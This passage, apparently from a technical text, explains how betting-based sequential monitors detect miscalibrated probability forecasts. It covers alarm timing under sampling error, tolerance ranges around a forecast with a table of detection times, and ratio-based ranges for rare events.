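Even a small error can trigger an alarm. As Kurečka and colleagues note, sampling noise alone makes a model learned from data almost certain to be slightly wrong. If such a model estimates a constant probability $q$ from $n$ outcomes, its typical error is $\sqrt{q(1-q)/n}$. Against an error of that size, the fastest monitor gains about $1/(2n)$ in log wealth per outcome, so its wealth reaches 20 after about $6n$ more outcomes. A model properly learned from 1,000 outcomes would therefore typically trigger an alarm after about 6,000 more.

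The time of the alarm gives a rough idea of the size of the error. For forecasts near 0.8, a wealth of 20 after 100 outcomes suggests an error of about 10 percentage points, while the same wealth after 10,000 outcomes suggests about 1 point. The error may be larger if it began late or the monitor's bets were poor. The interval for the average excess, described earlier, is a better guide to the error's size.

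Testing a tolerance range avoids alarms over trivial errors, but it also delays alarms over larger ones. In the windy line world, the true probabilities of 0.95 and 0.55 both lie outside the tolerance range of 0.65 to 0.85 around the forecast of 0.75.

When a range of probabilities is admissible, the payoffs of the fastest bet are each outcome's true probability divided by its probability under the nearest admissible forecast. If the true probability of success is 0.95 and the nearest admissible one is 0.85, the payoffs are $0.95/0.85=1.12$ for a success and $0.05/0.15=0.33$ for a failure. If the true probability is inside the range, the best choice is not to bet. The table shows how long the fastest monitor would typically take to reach a wealth of 20.

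| True probability | Testing exactly 0.75 | Testing the range 0.65 to 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 428 outcomes | No true alarm possible |
| 0.86 | 82 outcomes | about 7,500 outcomes |
| 0.95 | 21 outcomes | 59 outcomes |
| 0.55 | 32 outcomes | 141 outcomes |

With the tolerance, the wait for an alarm depends on how far the truth lies outside the range. An error of 11 points, which is easy to detect without the tolerance, then takes thousands of outcomes to detect.

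The limit on false alarms covers every process whose true probability stays within the range, whether that probability changes after each outcome or always stays at 0.65. A forecaster can therefore be overconfident by 10 points forever without violating the hypothesis, even though the total harm from that error keeps growing.

Some learning methods produce the range along with the model. For example, 750 successes in 1,000 trials give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.72 to 0.78. That interval has a 5% chance of missing the true success rate. If the monitor also works at the 5% level, the chance of an alarm when nothing has changed since the trials can be as high as 10%.

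A fixed tolerance is unsuitable for rare events. A tolerance of 0.10 around a forecast of 0.01 allows any probability up to 0.11, so accidents could happen eleven times as often as forecast without counting as a discrepancy. A range defined by a ratio, such as half to twice the stated probability, would allow only probabilities from 0.005 to 0.02.
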